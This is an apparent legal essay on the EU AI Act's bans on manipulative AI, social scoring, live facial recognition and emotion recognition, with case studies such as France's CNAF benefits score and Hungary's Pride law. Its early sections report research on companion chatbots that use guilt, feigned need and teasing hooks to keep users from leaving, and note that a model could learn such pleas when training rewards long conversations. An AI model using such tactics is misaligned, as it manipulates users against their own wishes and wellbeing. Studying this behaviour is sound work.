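| Causal link | His doctor blames the app | His spending and depression result from a divorce that the company could not have known about | The harm has an outside cause |

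With the polite chatbot, the man might still spend all his savings out of loneliness. The harm would be the same, but the company would not have bypassed his judgment. The ban follows the idea of autonomy most closely here. But merely telling him that he is talking to a machine might not be enough to make the pleas lawful. The Commission accepts that deceptive techniques can sometimes distort people's behaviour despite such notices.

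Pleas that never influence anyone probably fall outside the ban, even if the company wrote them to distort behaviour. Article 5 does cover techniques that merely have the "objective" of distorting behaviour, but the harm must come from decisions that people would not otherwise have made.

Significant harm will be the hardest condition to apply. In the Commission's examples, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour can fall under the ban, but one that uses human-like features to become more appealing, without being likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, does not. Most real apps probably lie somewhere between these two, and an authority that follows the Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly would leave many of them alone. Scale counts only if the effect on individuals is also significant, so it would make little difference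 that a million users each lose ten minutes a night. Consumer law could still apply, because feigning fear to sell an upgrade may well be a misleading or aggressive practice.

The ban would still apply if no employee had planned the pleas and the model had learned them because its training rewarded long conversations. The company would have a better defence if it had tested for such pleas and removed nearly all of them.

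If the user were 15 instead of 45, Article 5(1)(b) would probably apply. An authority would need to show only that the system exploited a vulnerability due to his age and distorted his behaviour in a harmful way, not that the pleas were manipulative or deceptive. The authority could also treat less severe harm as significant. The Commission gives the similar example of a system that simulates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children.

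### An experiment on saying goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied almost exactly this behaviour. They first tested six popular companion apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something interesting to come, or acting as though the user could not leave without permission.

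At least one tactic appeared in 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None appeared in the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random, one neutral and five manipulative. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

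| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says that it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

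Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

This research would help an authority most with the second condition. The test of the apps shows that several products on the market regularly answer a goodbye with emotional pressure, and Flourish shows that a companion app can do without it. Together, these findings make it harder for a company to call the pressure incidental. But the coders were not applying the legal definition. De Freitas and colleagues liken the tactics to the Act's "subliminal" techniques, but a plea that appears on the screen is not subliminal and is better described as "purposefully manipulative".

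The experiment is also good evidence that such messages change behaviour, because participants were randomly assigned the replies they received. But the third condition requires a material distortion and an appreciably impaired ability to decide, and it is debatable whether an extra minute and a half is enough. In about three quarters of the 250 conversations the researchers read in which people had replied to a manipulative message, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. These people had stayed longer than they intended, but they still knew what they wanted. The participants were also paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot, not to a companion they had known for months. The effect on a lonely and devoted user could be larger, or smaller if the user had grown used to the pleas.

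The HBS AI Institute's later summary of the research, *The Prompt*, adds that curiosity has less effect on people who notice that the chatbot is trying to manipulate them. This supports the Commission's emphasis on hidden influence and suggests that complaints are a poor guide to which tactics work. The hint had kept people talking the longest, but another 1,137 people who read such exchanges were no more inclined to abandon the app or criticise it publicly after the hint than after a neutral farewell.

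The study does not prove significant harm, and the researchers leave the question of psychological harm to future work. An authority would need evidence about real users over a much longer period. The most convincing evidence would come from switching off the pleas for a random half of an app's users and comparing the two groups' spending, sleep and mental health after several months. The company could do this fairly easily, but outside researchers would need its cooperation.

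## The ban on social scoring: equal standing and the limits of lawful evaluation

The ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is at least likely. The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) has no such threshold. It can apply when a score leads to someone being treated worse than other people, if that treatment occurs in an unrelated part of life or is unjustified or disproportionate. The wording covers much more than a government's score for every citizen, and the difficulty is explaining why it does not also cover every credit check.

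### The elements of Article 5(1)(c)

The ban concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The European Commission reads most of these words broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, address, health and family situation. The reference to time suggests that a single rating from one specific setting is not enough, but the Commission warns against using this condition to get around the ban.

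The score must also lead to bad treatment. It need not be the only cause, so an official who adds her own assessment may still be applying a banned score if the score plays a sufficiently important role. The ban can also apply when one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it. The treatment need only be "unfavourable", and the Commission gives the example of an extra inspection on suspicion of fraud. A reward can count too, because giving some people priority for housing moves others down the list.

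The ban covers unfavourable treatment in either of two cases. What one could call the context rule covers treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The proportionality rule covers treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to people's social behaviour or its gravity.

The 2021 proposal banned social scoring by public authorities. The lawmakers extended the ban to private bodies because, as García Majado explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, private scoring can also harm fundamental rights. They also dropped the proposal's reference to people's "trustworthiness", so a company cannot escape the ban by arguing that its score measures risk rather than character.

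The appeal to values is less straightforward because the ban also covers companies. A government that scores its residents affects their standing as citizens, whereas a single insurer that uses unrelated bank data to price life insurance (one of the Commission's examples) does not. But if most insurers, landlords and employers buy their scores from the same few firms, a person with a low score may be hardly better off than under a government scheme.

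### Exclusion, surveillance and data out of context

The AI Act warns that social scoring may discriminate against people and exclude whole groups, and it appeals to dignity, non-discrimination, equality and justice (recital 31). The European Commission's Guidelines add privacy, data protection, democracy, and equal access to public and private services (paragraph 148). Almost any unfair decision would conflict with at least one of these values, so the list does not identify what is specifically wrong with social scoring.

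Exclusion is the most serious consequence of social scoring, but the ban does not cover all exclusion and is not limited to it. A bank may lawfully refuse a mortgage to someone with large debts, while a banned score can lead to an extra tax inspection that excludes no one. Surveillance does not match the ban's scope either. People who know that they may lose a benefit over an overdue library book will probably feel watched, but Article 5(1)(c) can also apply to a score calculated from forms that people filled in themselves.

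The remaining possibility is that the wrong lies in judging people by data taken out of context. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, "contextual integrity", information should move only in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to an employer. On this theory, the wrong occurs as soon as the employer receives the diagnosis, whereas Article 5(1)(c) applies later, when a score leads or could lead to worse treatment.

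Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) offers a closer match. Walzer argued that a society can tolerate inequality within one area of life, such as business or education, as long as success or failure there does not determine a person's position everywhere else. A bad tenant may lose a flat, but should have the same standing as anyone else at the hospital or the tax office. The context rule protects this kind of equal standing. On this view, a more accurate score would not help, because the objection is to disadvantage spreading from one area of life to others.

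The proportionality rule is more like a rule about punishment, because the treatment must fit what the person did. In one of the Commission's examples, an agency uses a score to single out families and removes children after minor lapses such as missed doctor's appointments or traffic fines. But when a score uses only personal characteristics, such as having a low income or a teenage child, there is no behaviour whose "gravity" an official could compare with the treatment, so the official must ask instead whether the treatment is "unjustified".

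### Balancing inside the ban

According to recital 28, the banned practices contradict the Union's values, which suggests that no benefit can excuse them. But an authority has to apply the proportionality rule before it knows whether the ban applies. The European Commission wants it to compare the severity of the treatment with the gravity of the behaviour, in view of the legitimate aim, and to take into account "general ethical considerations" as well as fairness and social justice.

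A categorical ban can contain a threshold that takes judgment to apply. The European Court of Human Rights treats the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment as absolute, yet it decides whether treatment is severe enough to count by considering its duration, its effects and sometimes the victim's age and health. But it refuses to weigh the treatment against the public interest. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), it would not weigh a man's risk of torture in Tunisia against the danger he might pose if he stayed in Italy.

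Under the proportionality rule, by contrast, a scoring system's aim can count in its favour. A city may defend a harsh measure by showing that it prevents serious fraud. This resembles the test for limiting ordinary Charter rights more than the protection of dignity, which is supposed to allow no trade-offs. Dignity is still relevant in extreme cases. If a score brands a group as dangerous or inferior, in the way the Court condemned in *Commission v Hungary*, an authority has good reason to treat the score as banned without weighing its aim.

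The context rule is closer to a categorical ban, because mild treatment is no defence once the contexts are unrelated. Deciding whether they are unrelated still takes judgment. The Commission asks whether the data have an "apparent connection" to the purpose of the evaluation. A correlation cannot be enough, because the rule would then ban only scores with no predictive value. Suppose that people who return library books late are also more likely to miss rent payments. Using library records to evaluate tenants would still require some reason, apart from the correlation, why those records should matter to the decision.

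The Commission expects providers and deployers to show the authorities that a score is legitimate, uses only data from the related context and leads to proportionate treatment. It adds that meeting the requirements for high-risk systems may help, so good documentation can help a company show that its score was never banned. This burden makes sense when an authority wants to understand a system, but it is harder to reconcile with the presumption of innocence when the authority imposes a fine.

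### Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose

Recital 31 ends by stating that the ban should not affect "lawful evaluation practices" that serve a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. Article 5 contains no such exception, and a recital cannot create one. The sentence is best read as a reminder that most evaluations do not meet the conditions of the ban. The European Commission takes roughly this view and also requires the national law to comply with EU law. Otherwise, a state could legalise a score for all its residents by passing a statute.

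The Commission's examples of permitted scoring include credit scores, insurance premiums that rise with dangerous driving, and fraud detection, provided the data are relevant and the treatment proportionate. One could object that the lawmakers banned a practice hardly anyone in Europe uses while allowing the scoring that Europeans experience. Two of the Commission's examples of banned scoring resemble real European systems, a Dutch one that flagged parents for childcare benefit fraud and a Polish one that sorted the unemployed. But the authorities had abandoned both before the Act existed.

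One of the permitted examples is hard to defend. The Commission accepts that authorities may use data on refugees' behaviour in a camp for decisions about their resettlement or employment, because it considers the data relevant. It is not obvious why obeying camp rules should affect somebody's chances of a job. If a city did the same with data on its residents' behaviour in public housing, that would look like a clear breach of the context rule.

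Defenders of the exclusion can reply that lenders and states have to assess people. A bank that could not assess borrowers would lend to people who cannot repay, which would harm those borrowers as well as the bank. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 therefore requires lenders to assess creditworthiness, but it limits them to necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and it forbids them to obtain information from social networks. The exclusion is not much of a loophole where the law specifies the data like this, but it is more worrying where a law names only a legitimate purpose and leaves the choice of data to whoever builds the score.

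### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The leading case on scoring, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), concerned data protection law, not the AI Act. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the data as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

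Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would have had little protection, because SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had not made.

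The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The Court left the German court to examine whether German law met the last condition, but expressed serious doubts.

The European Commission uses *SCHUFA* to support its view that a score can fall under Article 5(1)(c) even if a different organisation acts on it. But *SCHUFA* interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions made without a human, so a bank can avoid that rule by having an employee genuinely assess each application. Such an assessment would not make a banned social score lawful, because the ban also covers scores that humans take into account.

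The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law prevails if an automated decision meets one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR but is banned under the AI Act, which "shall not affect" the GDPR. The ban probably applies, because the exceptions only lift Article 22's own restriction and don't give anyone a right to score people.

### The French benefits score

France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), pays benefits to 13.8 million households each month and uses a statistical score to help choose which ones to check. In *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), CNAF describes the version it introduced in January 2026, which estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF built the model from 12,000 randomly selected files that it had checked, 18% of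 which contained such an overpayment.

The score combines a 17-variable model for the months before CNAF began pre-filling claimants' income declarations with an 11-variable model for the months after. The table shows some of these variables with their odds ratios. An odds ratio is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of an overpayment compared with a reference group, other things being equal.

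| Feature of the household | Before pre-filled declarations | After |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Minimum-income benefit above €560 a month | 1.8 | Not used |
| A child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| A partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A household with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. If it also received more than €250 a month in in-work benefit, the first model would multiply those odds by 2.7, raising the risk to 23%. If it had a child over 19 as well, the risk would be 31%.

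CNAF left out claimants' sex, address and nationality, their past checks, and nearly all data on their behaviour, such as how often they contact the fund. It kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. The age of a child passed this test because some benefits stop when a child reaches a certain age or earns too much. An address failed because no benefit rule makes it relevant. This test is a sensible way to decide whether data have an "apparent connection" to a purpose, and it is stricter than asking whether the data improve the prediction.

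In 2024, the previous version of the score led to 166,000 checks. They made up less than 1% of all checks, most of which were automatic data comparisons, but 46% of the on-site checks by CNAF's inspectors. CNAF classified 7% of the score-driven cases as fraud.

#### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations challenged the score in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more have since joined. Amnesty International, one of the original fifteen, objected in *France* (2024) that the system singles out marginalised people, including disabled people and single parents. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the system analyses the data of more than 32 million people. It also reports that France's human rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits,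 told the court in October 2025 that the algorithm discriminates. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, and they expected a hearing in spring 2026. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The case rests on data protection and discrimination law, not on the AI Act. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, the claimants rely on *SCHUFA* to argue that calculating the score is already an automated decision. CNAF replies that the score does not trigger checks automatically, since inspectors also use other information and plan their visits to save travel. But the inspectors' list puts the highest scores first, and according to CNAF ethics committee minutes quoted by the claimants, inspectors check nearly all files in the top 1%. For those households at least, it is hard to deny that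 CNAF draws strongly on the score.

The claimants support their discrimination argument with an internal CNAF study in which recipients of several benefits were over-represented among the highest 5% of scores. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable, but accepts that the model targets low-income households more than richer ones. It defends this as unavoidable because most of the benefits at risk depend on income. The claimants answer that using income to calculate a benefit harms nobody, but using it to choose whom to inspect treats poorer people worse. French law, unlike the EU's equality directives, expressly protects people who are vulnerable because of their economic situation.

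#### Whether the ban on social scoring covers it

CNAF's score meets several conditions of Article 5(1)(c). It uses up to two years of data on personal characteristics and leads to extra inspections, which the Commission regards as unfavourable treatment. The Guidelines give a similar example, a welfare agency that predicts fraud in household allowances. A footnote to that example ends with the stray words "Familiales (CNAF)", so the drafters may well have had the French system in mind.

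However, the model may not count as an AI system. CNAF used logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and the Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some uses of it. The recitals also exclude systems that follow rules written entirely by people, but that exclusion does not seem to apply here because a computer estimated the model's weights from data.

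Even if the model counts as AI, the current version probably falls outside the ban. CNAF mainly uses data it already needs to pay benefits, which satisfies the context rule, whereas the welfare agency in the Commission's example uses data such as a spouse's nationality and behaviour on social platforms. Under the proportionality rule, a document check is a modest burden. A home visit is a heavier one, but still much less severe than the harm in the Dutch scandal, in which parents lost benefits and fell deeply into debt. The ban would be more likely to apply if CNAF stopped payments solely because of a high score.

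CNAF's strongest defence is that it must find mistakes, and it says it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025. This shows that the fund has to check people, but not that it has to score them. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale would make checks random unless specific information pointed to fraud. In November 2025, a working group of CNAF's ethics committee concluded that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

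Random selection would treat claimants more equally, but about four out of five checks would find no overpayment of the size CNAF is looking for. CNAF adds that random selection would mean inspecting more households with no income, which the score targets less because they have less to declare wrongly. Equality is therefore not a clear argument for either method, but it is a reason to measure how much the score improves on random selection, which CNAF plans to do.

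A separate dispute is a much clearer example of data crossing contexts. La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced in November that it was challenging the rules under which French police and welfare bodies exchange information. It reports that police request several thousand benefit checks a year, and that inspectors obtain details of people's private lives from police files, including files on victims. The law lets welfare bodies share any information useful for detecting fraud. This is close to what the context rule is meant to prevent, but Article 5 does not cover it as long as people rather than an AI system do the evaluating.

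### A landlord's tenant score

Suppose a company sells landlords a score from 0 to 100 for everyone who applies for a flat. Its machine-learning model uses three years of data on applicants' income, rent payments, online purchases, social media posts and disputes with employers. A housing company with 4,000 flats rejects anyone who scores below 50. A nurse who has always paid her rent scores 44, mainly because she orders food late at night and once criticised an employer online.

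The company supplies an AI system and the landlord uses it, so the ban can apply to both. The model evaluates people over three years, based on their behaviour and characteristics. The score also causes the treatment, because the landlord automatically rejects low scorers. If a letting agent interviewed every applicant and often ignored the score, the causal link would be weaker for the landlord, but the company might still be liable for selling a system that could produce such refusals.

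The context rule bans the score because the nurse's purchases and her criticism of an employer come from contexts unrelated to renting, and they kept her from getting a flat. She may be ordering food at night because she works night shifts, so the company can't justify the score by objecting that people who order at night receive more noise complaints, which is only a correlation. If she had caused serious noise in her last flat, the landlord could consider that.

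If the company removes the unrelated data, the proportionality rule still applies:

| What lowers the score | What the landlord does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of unpaid rent last year | Refuses the flat | Allowed |
| Income too low for the rent | Asks for a guarantor | Allowed |
| One payment four days late, three years ago | Refuses the flat | Probably banned as disproportionate |
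| The same late payment | All landlords who use the score refuse for five years | Banned as disproportionate |
| Low income, but rent always paid on time | Refuses the flat | Uncertain |

In the uncertain case, the applicant has done nothing wrong, so an authority cannot compare the refusal with any bad behaviour and must instead decide whether the refusal is unjustified. Equality is a reason to be suspicious of a score that keeps poorer people out of flats they have shown they can pay for. But a landlord may legitimately worry about future missed payments, and equality does not determine how much of a tenant's income may go on rent. The authority would need evidence, such as how often tenants with similar incomes and perfect payment records later fall behind.

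Even if the ban does not apply, the applicant can rely on *SCHUFA*, because the landlord draws strongly on a score that another company calculated. She could demand that a person review the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court also held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. These rights matter more because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring but not private renting as such, so the requirements for those systems may not apply to the tenant score unless it counts as a credit score.

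## Facial recognition and emotion recognition: bans with exceptions

The ban on social scoring leaves authorities to weigh a score's aim against the burden it imposes. For live facial recognition and emotion recognition, the lawmakers did much of the weighing themselves and wrote exceptions into Article 5. An obvious criticism is that these exceptions are inconsistent with recital 28's claim that the practices contradict human dignity, since no good purpose could excuse a practice that did.

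The European Court of Human Rights treated dignity as inviolable in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). A man had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt, and a senior police officer ordered a colleague to threaten the kidnapper with severe pain unless he revealed where the boy was. The police hoped to save the boy, who was already dead. The Court acknowledged their motive but still found inhuman treatment, because the prohibition has no exception for saving a life. The AI Act, by contrast, allows police to scan the face of everyone in a railway station to find a kidnapped child. Either the lawmakers permitted violations of dignity, or scanning faces for this purpose does not violate it.

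### When police may use live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) forbids police, and anyone acting on their behalf, from identifying people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible spaces. The European Commission also applies this ban to systems that recognise people by their voice or the way they walk. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport is not banned, because it only verifies who she is. Publicly accessible spaces include shops, stadiums and concert halls that charge for entry, but not websites, prisons or border checkpoints.

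Police may use such systems where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. To search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons.
2. To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
3. To locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if national law punishes that offence with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

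Annex II's sixteen entries include terrorism, murder and rape, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. Shoplifting is not among them, so police may not scan a street for a known shoplifter.

Even for a listed purpose, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". In one of the European Commission's examples, police scan everyone entering a city festival for people with outstanding arrest warrants, using a watchlist. The scan is illegal, even though some of the warrants are for drug trafficking. Using the system may be legal if the police have a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reasons to expect him at the festival.

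The Commission interprets this condition less strictly for terrorism. If police know that a group plans an attack at a certain time and place, but not who will carry it out, they may search for any member of the group, provided they have a database of the members' faces. In all these cases, "targeted" describes the people the police are looking for, but the cameras still scan everyone who walks past, most of whom have nothing to do with the search.

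### Authorisation, impact assessment and national law

Each member state decides whether to allow the police to use live facial recognition for all, some or none of the three excepted purposes. A state's police may not use the technology at all without a national law that meets the Act's conditions.

Where such a law exists, the police must first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. They must describe its purpose, the database of faces, the people it could harm, and what happens if it picks out the wrong person. The European Commission expected police to do this from February 2025, without waiting for the general rules on high-risk systems. Police must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database.

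A court or an independent administrative authority must then approve each use, and may do so only if the use is necessary, proportionate, and limited to the time, area and people that the search strictly requires. A prosecutor directing the investigation would probably not be independent enough. The Commission bases this on *Prokuratuur* (2021), in which the Court of Justice refused to let public prosecutors authorise access to telephone data for their own investigations. In an emergency, the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

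The police also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone, such as jailing them, solely because a facial recognition system reported a match. As a rule, two qualified people must check the match separately before the police act on it.

These conditions are demanding. The most valuable is probably the approval of each use, because a judge has to consider a concrete case. But the conditions apply more to using the system than to installing it. In another of the Commission's examples, police fit a city's main station with cameras capable of facial recognition and need no authorisation under the Act until they want to identify someone. Once the cameras are in place, a government that wants broader surveillance only has legal obstacles to remove.

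### Why only real-time identification?

The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. The lawmakers did not specify how long police must wait before a search stops being "real-time", but the European Commission considers the delay long enough at least when the person filmed has probably left the place. For example, identifying concertgoers as they arrive is real-time use, but searching footage of the arrivals after a fight has broken out and the concert has ended is not.

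The Act classifies retrospective facial recognition searches as high-risk rather than prohibited, and Article 26 will restrict how the police use them. Until the postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply, the limits on these searches come mainly from data protection law and national law.

In recital 32, the lawmakers justify the distinction by the immediate effect of live identification, which leaves little opportunity to check or correct a match. That concern is reasonable when armed officers are standing next to the person, but it does not apply to the other harms the recital mentions, a feeling of constant surveillance and a reluctance to join protests. Someone who fears losing her job for attending a demonstration has little reason to care whether the police identify her that afternoon or the following week. The EU's data protection authorities objected in 2021 that a delay does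 not make identification less intrusive.

The European Court of Human Rights considered both live and retrospective facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police appear to have used facial recognition to identify him from pictures on social media, and then, a few days later, to have used it live to find and arrest him in the metro. The Court found that this violated his right to private life, and stressed that his protest was peaceful and his offence minor. It required the strongest justification for live recognition, but it did not accept the retrospective search either. The judgment supports stricter rules for live use, but not as large a difference between the two as the Act makes.

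### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025, the Hungarian parliament banned assemblies that violated the 2021 child protection law, the statute at issue in *Commission v Hungary*. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. People who attended a banned assembly risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and organisers risked up to a year in prison. Parliament also let the police use facial recognition for all petty offences, so they could identify people whose only offence was taking part in a banned march.

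None of the exceptions in Article 5(1)(h) covers this. Attending a march is not in Annex II, and the penalty was a fine rather than four years in prison. Civil liberties groups therefore argued that the law breached the ban. Whether they were right depends mainly on when the police would have searched for a match:

| What the police or others do at a march | Does Article 5(1)(h) ban it? |
|---|---|
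| Police cameras compare each marcher's face with official photographs as the marchers pass | Yes |
| An officer secretly photographs one marcher with a phone and searches a database at once | Possibly, depending on the circumstances |
| The police film the march and search the footage a week later | No, but data protection law applies |
| With a judge's approval, the police look for one murder suspect whom they expect to attend | No, if national law allows such a search |
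| A shop on the route compares its customers with its own list of thieves | No, because the shop is not acting for the police, but data protection law applies |

The best argument for Hungary was that its law did not require live identification. The police could have recorded the march and identified people afterwards, as in the third row. But the law did not clearly limit them to this. If they sent in photographs while people were still marching and received names within minutes, the search would count as "real-time" under the European Commission's reading of the term.

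Hungary might also have argued, though weakly, that identifying marchers was not "law enforcement" because a petty offence is not a crime. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), the Court of Justice treated traffic offences as criminal for the purposes of data protection law, although Latvia classed them as administrative. The Act's definition of law enforcement also includes protecting public security, and the Commission mentions police measures at demonstrations as an example.

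The 2025 march did not settle the matter. The police had banned it but did not intervene when a crowd came anyway. Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, gives an estimate of 250,000 people. The organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000, according to Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026).

A state can breach EU law by keeping a conflicting statute, even if its officials never apply it. In a 1974 case, France had kept a law that reserved some jobs on merchant ships for French citizens, but insisted it did not apply the law to citizens of other member states. The Court of Justice still ruled against France, because the text left seamen uncertain about their rights. People deciding whether to join a banned march faced a similar uncertainty and risked a fine.

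#### After the change of government

Viktor Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped* (Lavers, 2026) reports that the authorities soon dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, for helping to organise the 2025 Pride march. The police did not ban or restrict Pride in June 2026.

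But the law had not yet changed. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Népszava that he suspected the police had acted on Orbán's instructions in 2025 and behaved differently in 2026 because of the new government. Rights groups asked parliament to repeal the rules because the authorities could still have used them to harass marchers, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

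On 13 October 2026, parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), the new text protects children from material that can "seriously impair" their development, without singling out homosexuality or gender identity. The police have therefore probably lost their main ground for banning Pride. But Robson's report of the vote mentions no change to the facial recognition rules. The 2025 extension covered petty offences in general, so it would remain in force unless parliament repealed it separately.

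### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Based on the Act's definition of emotion recognition, the European Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that looks for anger in the text of an email. A system recognises emotion if it concludes that an employee is happy, but not if it only detects that she is smiling. Pain and fatigue count as physical states rather than emotions, so an employer doesn't need the safety exception to use a system that warns drowsy lorry drivers.

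In recital 44, the lawmakers give two main reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in schools. The technology is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and it intrudes on people who have less power than their employer or school. Unreliability cannot support a permanent ban, because that objection would disappear if the systems became accurate. Any argument from dignity has to rest on the intrusion, which would get worse with accuracy, since an employer who could read a worker's feelings would intrude on her more than one who was guessing.

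The Commission's examples show how much depends on who is on the other side of the camera or microphone:

| Setting | Banned | Outside the ban or within an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger | Tracking callers' anger |
| Supermarket | Tracking whether cashiers are happy | Looking for customers who seem about to commit a robbery |
| Language app | A school requires its pupils to use an app that infers emotions | Someone uses the same app privately |
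| Online exam | Detecting a student's anxiety | Following a student's eye movements to detect cheating |
| Stress detection | Monitoring office staff's well-being | Warning when a stressed worker is handling dangerous chemicals |

Unequal power explains the first row better than a general right to keep one's emotions private, which would protect callers as much as employees. A caller can hang up, at least if she knows about the system, while an employee may lose her job if she refuses. Having to reveal one's feelings to someone with power over one's life is plausibly an indignity. But asylum seekers, prisoners and suspects under questioning depend on officials at least as much as workers depend on employers, and this ban does not protect them. The Act generally classes emotion recognition used on them as high-risk instead.

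The European Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and an employer may not use one to look for signs of burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. The employer must also show that no less intrusive method would work, and may not use the data for anything else, such as assessing performance. Member states can go further and forbid employers to use emotion recognition even for medical purposes.

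The Commission is less strict about some uses, which it places outside the ban without any basis in the wording of Article 5. It allows a call centre to analyse employees' emotions for personal training if the results do not reach the human resources department or affect the employees' jobs. It also allows a system that monitors a football crowd for aggression and unavoidably scans the security guards too, which is easy to defend because the system's purpose is not to assess the guards. The training example is harder to defend, because employees may find it difficult to refuse "voluntary" training from their employer, and that imbalance of power is the reason for the ban.

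### Patients and the medical exceptions

Some health lawyers fear that medical exceptions expose the people who most need protection, such as psychiatric patients, children with developmental disorders and residents of care homes. These people often cannot refuse, so their consent may mean little. An institution may also describe a system as therapeutic when it mainly saves staff time. A stricter rule would require proof that the treatment needs the system, that no less intrusive design would work, and that the benefit outweighs the loss of autonomy and mental privacy. It would also let patients decline without losing access to care.

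The concern is justified, but for emotion recognition the cause is usually the scope of the ban rather than the medical exception. A patient in a waiting room is neither at work nor in education, so Article 5(1)(f) does not protect her. The European Commission confirms that the ban does not cover doctors who use emotion recognition when they examine patients. Even a hospital that prioritised patients by how angry they looked would probably not breach the ban, although it might well violate data protection or equality law. To protect these patients, lawmakers would have to extend the ban to healthcare, because tightening the exception would not help them.

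The exception matters more in schools and workplaces. The Commission gives the example of a system that helps employees or students with autism, which could work by interpreting their colleagues' emotions for them. Such a system would read one person's face for another person's benefit. A disabled employee's claim to equal participation is a serious reason to allow this, but the colleagues' privacy still matters. A system that shows the result only to the employee and stores nothing would respect both far better than one that reports to a manager.

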